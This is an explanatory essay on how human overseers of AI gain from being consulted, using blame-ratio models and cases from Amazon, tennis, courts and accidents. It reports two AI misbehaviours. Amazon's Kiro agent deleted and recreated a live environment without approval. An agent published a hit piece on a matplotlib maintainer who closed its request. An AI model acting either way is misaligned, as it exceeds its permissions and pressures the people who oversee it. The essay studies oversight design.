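# When human overseers of AI gain from being consulted rather than from good outcomes

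## What is a human overseer for, and what else can the overseer gain?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving a person the authority to approve, refuse, correct or stop what an automated system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces two of that person's duties to older fields: preventing unintended harm, an idea from aviation, and authorising consequential actions, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and some deployers (the organisations that put an AI system to use and appoint its overseers) have their own approval rules. Such rules generally assume that the overseer wants a good outcome, and most overseers probably do. But their salaries, fees, reputations and legal risks can depend more on whether anyone asks for their approval, and on what the record shows afterwards,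 than on how things turn out.

An incident at Amazon in December 2025 illustrates the problem. Engineers in the company's cloud division had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that can run commands as well as give advice, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times's sources, as summarised by GeekWire, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Gizmodo reported that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this time it had an engineer's broad permissions and could proceed without any approval. Amazon disputes the emphasis on Kiro, attributing the interruption to "user error" in the form of a misconfigured access role, and describes the event as very limited, affecting one service in one region.

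Suppose Kiro had asked for permission to delete and rebuild the environment. The request goes to a fictional engineer, Ingrid Moen, and the log will show her name beside her answer.

If Moen approves and the rebuild works, the fault disappears, customers notice nothing, and she gains very little. If she approves and the service goes down for 13 hours, any inquiry starts with her name. If she refuses, the fault stays until somebody repairs it by hand, and the delay burdens her colleagues and customers. Nobody can show that the rebuild would have worked, so the refusal seldom counts against her. She also gets no credit if it would have failed, since nobody sees an outage that did not happen. Whatever she answers, the request reminds the company that it still needs an engineer of her rank, and it leaves a record that a person looked. An overseer's *consultation payoff* is what she gains from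 being asked, whatever the outcome.

Amazon's own account has the same structure. It blamed people's settings, and its remedies included more approval by people, in the form of mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A few months later, according to a report relayed in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), an Amazon executive wanted more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person that a procedure requires before an action goes ahead. It gives that person a task, some authority and some risk.

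### Before, during and after the action

The timing of oversight affects what the overseer stands to gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system at work and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance afterwards.

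Approval in advance gives the strongest control but is the slowest form of oversight, and when requests come in quickly it turns into rubber-stamping, or approving without a review that could have changed the decision. Monitoring is faster but depends on the overseer's vigilance, which fades. Later review can handle large volumes but discovers harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with advance approval kept for decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. It considers it impossible to approve every action of an agent working through a long task.

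Overseers gain most from being consulted when they approve actions in advance, because they are asked about every action and sign every answer. An overseer who monitors has nothing to sign on an ordinary day, though she can still be blamed for missing an alarm. A reviewer who sees only monthly totals is even less involved in any single decision.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight by role. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order that the model be retrained. They judge all of this work by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer who benefits from being consulted does so whether or not the review reduces harm.

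A deployer can decide in advance when to consult a person by listing the actions that need a sign-off. The system can also decide case by case, and its choice to pass a decision to a person instead of acting itself is called *deferral*. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a classifier returns a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system acts on the answer if the set holds only one, and otherwise a person chooses. On certain tasks, the combined decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from within the set. The rule measures the machine's uncertainty, but it accepts the person's answer as given and doesn't account for what she gains by being asked.

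How much an overseer can gain from being consulted depends on how the oversight is designed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and close back-and-forth between the machine and the person. It finds that these arrangements differ greatly in legal status and safety, although all of them count as having a "human in the loop". The incentives also differ, since an overseer paid per question earns one fee for a single final decision and possibly dozens for the back-and-forth.

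### Nine reasons to have a person there

Whether an overseer's private gain does damage depends on what the overseer was there to do, and rule-makers often don't say. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, and one person frequently fills several of them.

| Role | Purpose | What the person needs in order to fill it |
|---|---|---|
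| Corrective | Catch factual errors, adapt a general result to an unusual case, counter bias | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Working controls and the ability to use them |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the people affected can accept or contest | Insight into the decision, though no power to change it |
| Dignitary | Spare people the experience of a machine alone deciding about them | Disputed: presence, or a real chance to hear them out |
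| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Power, information and time, if the responsibility is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Presence |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Human slowness |
| "Warm body" | Keep a person in a job | Presence |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Ability to translate between the two |

Most people think of overseers as correcting an AI's mistakes, and this role can matter a great deal. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the reviewers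 helped. The reviewers were still unreliable, since they let through so many false accusations.

For the roles lower in the table, the quality of the review stops mattering. A "warm body" only has to be present. A "stand-in" shows that somebody acted, whether or not they checked anything, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. Accountability can also involve a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a decision she had no real power to affect. Crootof and colleagues observe that a "mere powerless presence" may be enough for this purpose. On the strong form of the dignity argument, human involvement by itself makes a decision more humane. They find the weaker form more palatable, in which the person must do something useful for whoever the decision concerns, such as listening to an objection.

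These purposes can be legitimate. A legislature may decide that truck drivers' jobs are worth some extra cost in shipping. But it is a problem when people defend one purpose by citing another. Crootof and colleagues write that job-preserving aims are often "cloaked in corrective arguments." Professionals who want to stay employed can easily say that somebody must be there to catch mistakes. Such arguments make it easy to overlook alternatives. If errors are the real worry, a regulator could demand a more accurate algorithm, which might eliminate jobs but would also remove the errors that the human introduces.

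### Four private incentives

The nine roles describe what a rule-maker might want from the overseer. The overseer might want other things from the role, and four of them matter for oversight.

Legal cover is the protection that a recorded approval gives to anyone who can point to it. The deployer can show that a person looked, and the overseer can show that she followed the procedure. Because the protection comes from the record, people who want it have a reason to favour more requests for approval and whichever answer is easiest to defend on paper, which is often to agree with the machine. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if they think they could not explain the override well.

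An overseer who worries about keeping her job benefits from being needed, so she gains when the system asks her more often and when she visibly changes something. Sterz and colleagues mention people who deliberately overwrite outputs to feel "needed", which they attribute to badly designed jobs. Wanting to be needed also gives an overseer a reason to resist any improvement that would let the system act alone.

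An overseer can gain from the sign-off itself, through a fee for each review or standing as the person whose signature counts. A fee rewards doing many short reviews, and approving wherever a refusal would hold up the queue or lose the client. Salaried staff can face similar incentives, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement. The effect of standing is less predictable, since an occasional conspicuous refusal may add to it.

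The risk of blame gives people a reason to avoid being asked. Once they have been asked, whether that risk pushes them to approve or refuse depends on which decision leaves a record. In Moen's case approval does, so she has reason to refuse, delay or order another check. Doing so is *defensive refusal* when approval would have been better for the people affected. Where overseers must explain overriding the system, the same fear leads them to agree with it. Signing can therefore protect an overseer from blame or expose her to it. At the extreme, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

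### Motive and attention

None of this behaviour proves a bad incentive. A reviewer who approves everything may be doing so to collect fees, but she may also be exhausted, out of her depth, or subject to *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that such over-reliance can develop even when the person keeps formal authority. A reviewer who refuses often may be protecting herself, but she may also trust the machine too little, or have good reasons to refuse.

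Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions: she can make a difference to the outcome (causal power), she knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), she is in command of her own actions (self-control), and she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests (fitting intentions). Lack of expertise mainly damages her knowledge, while exhaustion damages both knowledge and self-control. Conflicting interests can ruin the oversight even when her knowledge and self-control are intact, because they affect her intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must guard against unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper, her duty to invite the best conflicts with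 that remedy, even if she recognizes the problem.

An overseer's motives are not fully separate from the other causes of poor oversight. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and automation bias as threats to intentions as well, because long experience of a reliable machine can make people careless about the job. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Rest helps a tired reviewer, training helps an unskilled one, and an interface that makes people think before they see the machine's answer may reduce over-reliance. None of these changes what the overseer gains by signing off. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), although mainly about user interfaces, calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked dimension. Pay, targets and liability are part of that job. The strongest evidence about motive would come from changing those terms while keeping the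 cases the same, and seeing whether the decisions change.

Guessing an overseer's motive from a single refusal is much less reliable. In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project required new code to have a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh that attributed the refusal to insecurity and imagined him thinking, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a surge of low-quality submissions from coding agents was already straining the maintainers' capacity to review. More requests meant more unpaid work for him, which is nearly the opposite of gaining from being consulted. Job preservation was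 an easy explanation for the agent to give, but the facts fit a disagreement about policy better.

A wish to be consulted can also do good. Crootof and colleagues accept that job-preserving and corrective aims often coincide and can then reinforce each other. For example, someone who keeps her job by catching errors has a reason to catch them. Accountability can make an overseer more attentive or more defensive. If Amazon judged Moen on both the outages she let through and the repairs she held up, her liking for being asked would do customers little harm. If it counted only her signatures, she could be rated well even if the service did badly. We therefore need to ask when an incentive to be consulted makes oversight worse, and when it is harmless or useful.

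## How do private incentives change what an overseer decides?

An overseer who approves a risky action usually gets a little of the benefit if it goes well and some of the blame if it goes badly. The ratio of these shares alone can make an attentive, competent person refuse or approve nearly everything. A small model illustrates how, using invented numbers and not drawn from any published study.

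Suppose an AI agent asks to carry out an action that brings a benefit B if it works and a harm H if it fails, and the chance of failure is p. The overseer receives a share g of the benefit. If the action fails after she approved it, she bears a share λ of the harm. If she refuses, she gains and loses nothing. Approval then brings her (1 − p)gB on average and costs her pλH, so she approves when the first amount is larger. Dividing both by g and rearranging gives her approval threshold:

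p < B/(B + rH), where r = λ/g

The *blame ratio* r is the overseer's share of the harm from a request she approves, divided by her share of the benefit. When r = 1, she weighs benefit and harm in the same proportion as they fall on everyone affected, so her threshold is right. The table uses a benefit of 10 and a harm of 40. Its last two columns give the average result per request for everyone affected, counting a refusal as zero.

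| Blame ratio | She approves if the risk is below | Average result, risks spread evenly from 0 to 10% | Average result, risks spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | about 2.4% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | about 71% | 7.5 | −5.6 |

At a blame ratio of 10, the overseer practises defensive refusal. She turns down an action with a 10 per cent risk of failure, even though it is worth 5 on average (0.9 × 10 minus 0.1 × 40). At a ratio of 0.1, she approves an action that is as likely to fail as to work, which loses 15 on average. She is effectively rubber-stamping, because even if she reads the request closely, hardly anything she could find in it would change her answer.

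The damage from either habit depends on how common dangerous requests are. When nearly all requests are safe, the lenient overseer does as well as the ideal one, while the defensive overseer loses most of the value. When dangerous requests are common, the lenient overseer does worse than a rule forbidding every action, which would score zero. Moen, the fictional Amazon engineer, is close to the defensive extreme because her share g in a successful repair is nearly zero, which makes r very large.

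The ratio of the overseer's share of the harm to her share of the benefit determines her decision, but the size of those shares affects how carefully she investigates. If she bears a thousandth of the harm and receives a thousandth of the benefit, she has the ideal threshold but almost no reason to work out what p is.

### A fee for every question

Suppose the overseer also receives a fee b for each consultation, and handling it takes effort that she values at c. Because she can refuse at no loss to herself, being asked is worth at least b − c to her. If b exceeds c, she wants the agent to refer every case to her, whether or not her review helps anyone.

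Suppose an overseer receives a tenth of any benefit, bears a tenth of any harm, and earns a fee of 0.3 for effort that costs her 0.1. An action with a 1 per cent risk is worth 9.5 on average, and she will approve it. Asking her only adds delay and effort, but she gains at least 0.2. If she bears all of the harm while still receiving a tenth of the benefit, her blame ratio is 10, and she refuses an action with a 5 per cent risk. She still gains 0.2, but the refusal forgoes an expected gain of 7.5. An AI agent that decides when to ask her therefore affects her income as well as her workload.

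This result assumes that the overseer gains nothing from actions the agent takes without her. If she also shared in the gains from those actions, and took no blame for them, it would take a larger fee to make her prefer being asked. If the fee doesn't make up for the effort of answering, as it didn't for matplotlib's unpaid maintainers, extra questions can be a burden.

Once an overseer has a request in front of her, a flat fee per review gives her no reason to favor one answer over another, since she is paid either way. But it rewards her for reviewing quickly, because the fee doesn't depend on how much effort she puts in.

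### Who decides whether to ask her again

The fee starts to affect her decision when approving or refusing changes how many consultations she is paid for later. Let F be the value of the future consultations she gains by approving rather than refusing. F is negative if refusing brings her more work. Her threshold becomes (gB + F)/(gB + λH), which is (1 + F)/5 with the same one-tenth shares.

If the party she checks also chooses its reviewer, F is positive. An F of 0.5, the value of two or three future questions at 0.2 each, raises her threshold from 20 to 30 per cent. A client with twenty more questions to offer, worth 4 in total, can get anything approved. F is negative for an overseer whose post depends on appearing necessary, because finding a problem shows that she is needed. An F of −0.5 lowers her threshold to 10 per cent, and she will refuse everything if approval would lose her five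 future questions. It takes a smaller incentive to make her refuse everything than to make her approve everything because her share in the benefit of an approval is small.

Both of these overseers have a blame ratio of 1, so someone who examined only their liability would find nothing wrong. How much harm they do depends on the setting. Where an agent's errors are hard to see, an overseer with a reason to look for them may find real ones, and only the unfounded objections do damage. A third party who assigned reviewers without regard to their past answers would bring F to zero.

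An official can favour the party she checks without being paid to. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models regulators who sincerely want to do a good job but also want to look competent to their peers and future employers. A regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous about a utility company's prices without knowing for certain whether the company's costs are high or low. Able regulators get more accurate information than less able ones, and each regulator knows which kind she is. The company knows its true costs, and it threatens to complain in public, or "squawk", if she is tough by mistake, but keeps quiet about generous mistakes.

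Outsiders can assess a regulator's judgement after a tough decision but not after a generous one. Able regulators follow their evidence, but less able ones sometimes make the generous decision regardless of what it shows. If less able regulators were always generous, a tough decision would prove ability, so they would want to make tough decisions too. Regulators therefore make too many generous decisions, and this bias grows as they care more about their reputations.

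Leaver tested this against the older theory of *capture*, in which companies win regulators over with favours. When costs are falling, longer terms of office should lead to fewer price reviews if companies find it cheaper to bribe regulators who stay longer, but to more reviews if regulators are avoiding criticism, because longer terms ease the pressure. Data on American state utility commissions and the electricity companies they regulate fit the second prediction. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with an average rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly probability of a review. The rise was about 12 points where operating expenses were lowest, and there was no rise where they were highest.

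Each extra year in term length was also associated with household electricity prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver converts this into roughly $20 per household a year, but the conversion assumes that each household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, which looks too high for electricity alone. States choose their own term lengths, and although Leaver tries to correct for this, other differences between states could still explain part of the result.

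For overseers of AI agents, the direction of the bias would depend on who is able to complain. Engineers notice at once when a reviewer blocks their work, but people harmed by a bad approval may never learn that anyone reviewed the work, so the reviewer has reason to be lenient. She has reason to be strict if failures after approval are public and refusals go unnoticed. Leaver's remedy also conflicts with the usual advice to prevent capture by keeping officials' terms short. An overseer on a short contract is more exposed to this pressure because she has to think about her next job.

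### Authority without information

Overseers with no distorted incentive can also approve everything because they know less than the party they supervise. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects is worth doing. They may prefer different projects, because the subordinate gets private benefits such as an easier job or better career prospects. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing and the subordinate has learned something, she accepts his proposal, since she might choose something worse by herself.

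Suppose she holds the right to decide in every case but has only a 20 per cent chance of becoming informed, while he has a 90 per cent chance. She makes the real choice in 20 per cent of cases. He makes it in 72 per cent, when he is informed and she is not (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 per cent, neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

Checking more would give the superior more control but reduce her subordinate's initiative. He benefits from his effort mainly when she is uninformed, so if her chance of being informed rose to 80 per cent, he would gain only a quarter as much from extra effort as before. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a good organisation deliberately keeps superiors somewhat overloaded to preserve their subordinates' initiative. This argument applies poorly to an AI agent, which presumably searches just as thoroughly when somebody may overrule it. Their account of how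 superiors lose real authority applies better. Superiors lose it when they have too many subordinates, when decisions are urgent, and when several of them must agree before anyone can intervene. An engineer who approves the actions of a dozen fast agents could face all three conditions.

Rubber-stamping makes sense in this model because the subordinate's favourite project also benefits the superior on average. When an AI agent's actions can do serious harm, the blame ratio matters again. An overseer who cannot tell requests apart has to judge them all by the average. With a benefit of 10, a harm of 40 and an average risk of 5 per cent, she approves everything if her blame ratio is 1 and refuses everything if it is 10. Better information would help her only if her incentives let her use it.

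### When the machine's advice moves the blame

So far the blame ratio has been fixed by the overseer's job, but it can also change from case to case, depending on what the machine advised. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study a person who must choose between a safe and a risky action after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, such as a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. Their ideal threshold is the one above with a blame ratio of 1. They then add a private penalty for mistakes made against the algorithm's advice. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge's penalty is larger if the algorithm recommended jail than if it recommended release.

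With the same benefit of 10 and harm of 40, the judge should accept the risky action if the risk of harm is at most 20 per cent. Suppose she also faces a penalty of 50 for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. If the algorithm recommends safety, the harm counts as 90 to her, and the threshold drops to 10 per cent. If it recommends the risky action, and the same penalty applies to excessive caution, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The penalty gives the advice an effect on her decision beyond anything she learns from it. It makes her less willing to depart from the advice, whichever action the algorithm recommends, so she makes less use of what only she has noticed, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

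McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this loss can be large enough to make a recommendation worse than none. They attribute the penalty partly to ordinary loss aversion and partly to institutions. For example, doctors facing a malpractice claim have to show that they followed accepted practice, which may come to include an algorithm's recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty to be larger for some errors than for others. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit. Similarly, jailing a defendant unnecessarily is hard to detect as an error, because nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released.

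If people are afraid to override a particular recommendation, the algorithm should generally give it less often than its estimates alone would justify. The algorithm can also return "don't know" when it is least certain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, if this neutral answer carries no penalty, a well-chosen rule makes the combined decisions at least as good as those the person or the algorithm would make alone.

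Withholding numerical risk scores in the middle of the range removes information, so a person with undistorted incentives would make worse decisions. But for a person who treats every score as an instruction, the freedom to use her own judgment can outweigh that loss, provided she doesn't take a missing score as a warning.

This remedy assumes that the person and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If they don't, following the algorithm more closely can improve decisions. An overseer with a blame ratio of 0.1 approves far too much, and she might approve less if she were afraid to override a warning.

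Evidence from American courts supports the central assumption. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. It finds that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, separately from the effect of the algorithm's predictions. Albright considers the pattern consistent with a change in the consequences of certain decisions for judges. A judge who releases someone on a lenient recommendation can point to it afterwards.

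### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis is a rare case where researchers can compare experts' decisions before and after a machine could overrule them. Hawk-Eye uses several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From March 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a call, and the Hawk-Eye reconstruction appeared on a large screen in the stadium. The system had already been recording matches for broadcasters, so the umpires' earlier accuracy is also known. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) compared 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without challenges with 589 matches from 28 tournaments that allowed them.

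Before the change, umpires misjudged 0.6 per cent of all bounces, but about 14 per cent of those within 100 millimetres of the line and 33 per cent of those within 20 millimetres. Afterwards, their error rate within 100 millimetres fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8 per cent. That improvement is too small to distinguish from chance once the comparison accounts for differences between points and matches.

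The kinds of error changed more clearly. Umpires called 49 per cent of balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line "in", up from 43 per cent. The error rate on balls just outside the line therefore rose by 8.6 percentage points. It fell by 4.1 points on balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, and by 7.7 points on balls 20 to 40 millimetres inside. The full shift took more than a year to appear.

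Almog and colleagues explain the direction of the change by what happens after a call is overturned. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball "in", a successful challenge gives the challenger the point, as should have happened. If she wrongly calls it "out", she stops a rally that can't be resumed, and she has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often with an angry player in front of her. Wrong "out" calls became more unpleasant for umpires, who made fewer of them but wrongly called more balls "in".

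To put a number on the unpleasantness, Almog and colleagues built a model in which an umpire chooses how much attention to pay and how sure she must be before calling a ball out. They worked in two steps:

- From the matches without challenges, they inferred how costly accurate attention was. Umpires' "in" calls were right 85 per cent of the time and their "out" calls 88 per cent, and the model gives the cost of attention that would make stopping at that accuracy worthwhile.
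- They assumed that seeing the ball was just as hard afterwards, and added the rate at which players challenged wrong calls, a little over 40 per cent. Whatever change in the umpires' accuracy remained unexplained, the model attributed to a penalty for being overruled.

If a correct call is worth 1 to an umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0, the estimated value of a wrong "out" call that Hawk-Eye reversed was about −0.37. Umpires apparently preferred such a mistake to go uncorrected, even though the correction helped the match. Almog and colleagues describe umpires as caring 37 per cent more about these errors than they did before Hawk-Eye review. For wrong "in" calls, the value stayed close to zero.

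This estimate is less certain than the shift itself. An umpire who cared only about fair matches would also start to favour "in", because a challenge can fully repair a wrong "in" call but not always a wrong "out" call. The model treats that concern as part of an umpire's dislike of being overruled, so the estimate doesn't separate embarrassment from concern for fairness. Career worries probably explain little, since the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during those years. A November 2026 revision by Almog and colleagues no longer includes the estimate.

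The revised analysis also follows umpires within matches. After Hawk-Eye changed an "out" call to "in", umpires shifted towards "in" on later close calls, by 11.5 percentage points more than after an "out" call that had survived a challenge. After a change from "in" to "out", they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points, though this estimate is less certain. The difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance, so umpires may be responding to any correction, as well as to the particular awkwardness of having wrongly stopped a rally.

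The main shift also has a weakness, because its "before" data come from only seven tournaments. Errors on balls just outside the line rose by 14.5 percentage points more than the average change on balls up to 40 millimetres inside it, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 26 points. When Almog and colleagues restrict the comparison to events they observed both with and without challenges, the difference falls to 10 points and could be due to chance.

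The shift was strongest in the early rounds, where organisers use less experienced officials, and much weaker from the quarter-finals on. This resembles Leaver's prediction that less able officials do the most to avoid criticism, although the later rounds also have fewer matches.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system of challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.1 million pitches from twelve seasons. Umpires shifted the edge of their called strike zone towards the machine's by more than the trend of earlier years would predict. After an overturned call, they adjusted nearby calls, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. The league changed its definition of the strike zone at the same time, which may partly explain the shift towards the machine's zone.

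### From line calls to AI agents

Hawk-Eye reviews a tennis umpire's calls, whereas an overseer of AI is the one reviewing a machine. The umpire is more like an overseer whose approvals someone else audits later, though the two still differ. Hawk-Eye is nearly always right and answers within moments, and umpires have no private information that could justify disagreeing with it. Almog and colleagues expect people to respond differently to a less reliable reviewer, whose corrections they can reasonably dispute. An overseer of an AI agent is often there because she knows something the agent doesn't, and an auditor might wrongly mark her down for using that knowledge.

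Tennis also exposes both kinds of mistake, because players can challenge an "in" call as easily as an "out" call, and the screen shows whether the call was right. An overseer's refusals, like Moen's, usually go untested. Audits that can catch only bad approvals would raise her blame ratio and push her towards refusal, even if the auditors were perfectly accurate.

The tennis evidence is also limited to the blame ratio. It doesn't cover fees or job security that depend on being consulted, because umpires call every ball whether or not anyone challenges it and earn nothing extra from a challenge. Evidence on the effect of a consultation fee has to come from settings where reviewers are paid by the case or where their next assignment depends on the last one.

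## Does being in the loop protect the overseer or expose them to blame?

The blame ratio assumes the overseer's share of a harm is already known. After an accident, investigators, journalists, prosecutors and juries have to work out that share, and the overseer can only guess beforehand what they will decide. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they tend to overstate it when a person shares control with an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

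Elish thinks overseers can end up with the blame without anyone planning it. Designers let the automation do the routine work and expect a person to take over when it fails. That person is then the last one at the controls before the harm, often with little time and poor information. The engineers and managers who created the situation made their decisions months or years earlier, so their part is harder to see.

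### A reactor and an airliner

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The backup pipes could not supply water because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

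Nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators controlled the pumps but lacked the information to use them well. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Early news coverage, which relied on statements from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, still focused on operator error. A presidential commission later described systemic causes but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

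The pilots in Elish's second case had more real power. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the computer's usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. For a minute or more, the crew had enough height to end the stall by pushing the nose down.

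The aircraft's design made this harder to work out. At extreme angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so lowering the nose brought the warning back. The two control sticks also gave no sign that one pilot was pushing while the other pulled. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots controlled the plane in those minutes, but they had not chosen its sensors, its warnings or their own training. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. French investigators listed several such factors alongside the crew's mistakes, while American news coverage led with the pilots. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. They count the software as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time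 to take over, so after that only the pilot can officially fail.

French courts have since disagreed about the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (Daily Sabah, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is a few minutes of revenue according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The president of the victims' association said the judgment had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The judgment is not final, as Airbus has announced an appeal to France's highest court (*AF447 Flight*, 2026) and Air France plans one too.

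Blame can therefore move from the operators to the companies, but here it took 17 years. A correction that late does little to change an overseer's incentives, because their job may depend on what people conclude in the first few weeks.

Elish includes one case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it deliver radiation while indicating to the technician that it had not. The technicians could have learned of the failure only from patients who reported pain. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when the machine has worked as designed.

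She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She also writes mainly about American public opinion on blame, which can influence courts but does not bind them.

### The Uber test driver

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and feet near the controls, and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

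| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, after which an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
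| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard to make it less severe.

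Uber had made other choices that left more to the driver. Its system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely watched the videos.

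Vasquez was still negligent by any ordinary standard. The NTSB found that her phone had streamed video throughout the trip and that she had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or lessen its force. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), however, her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

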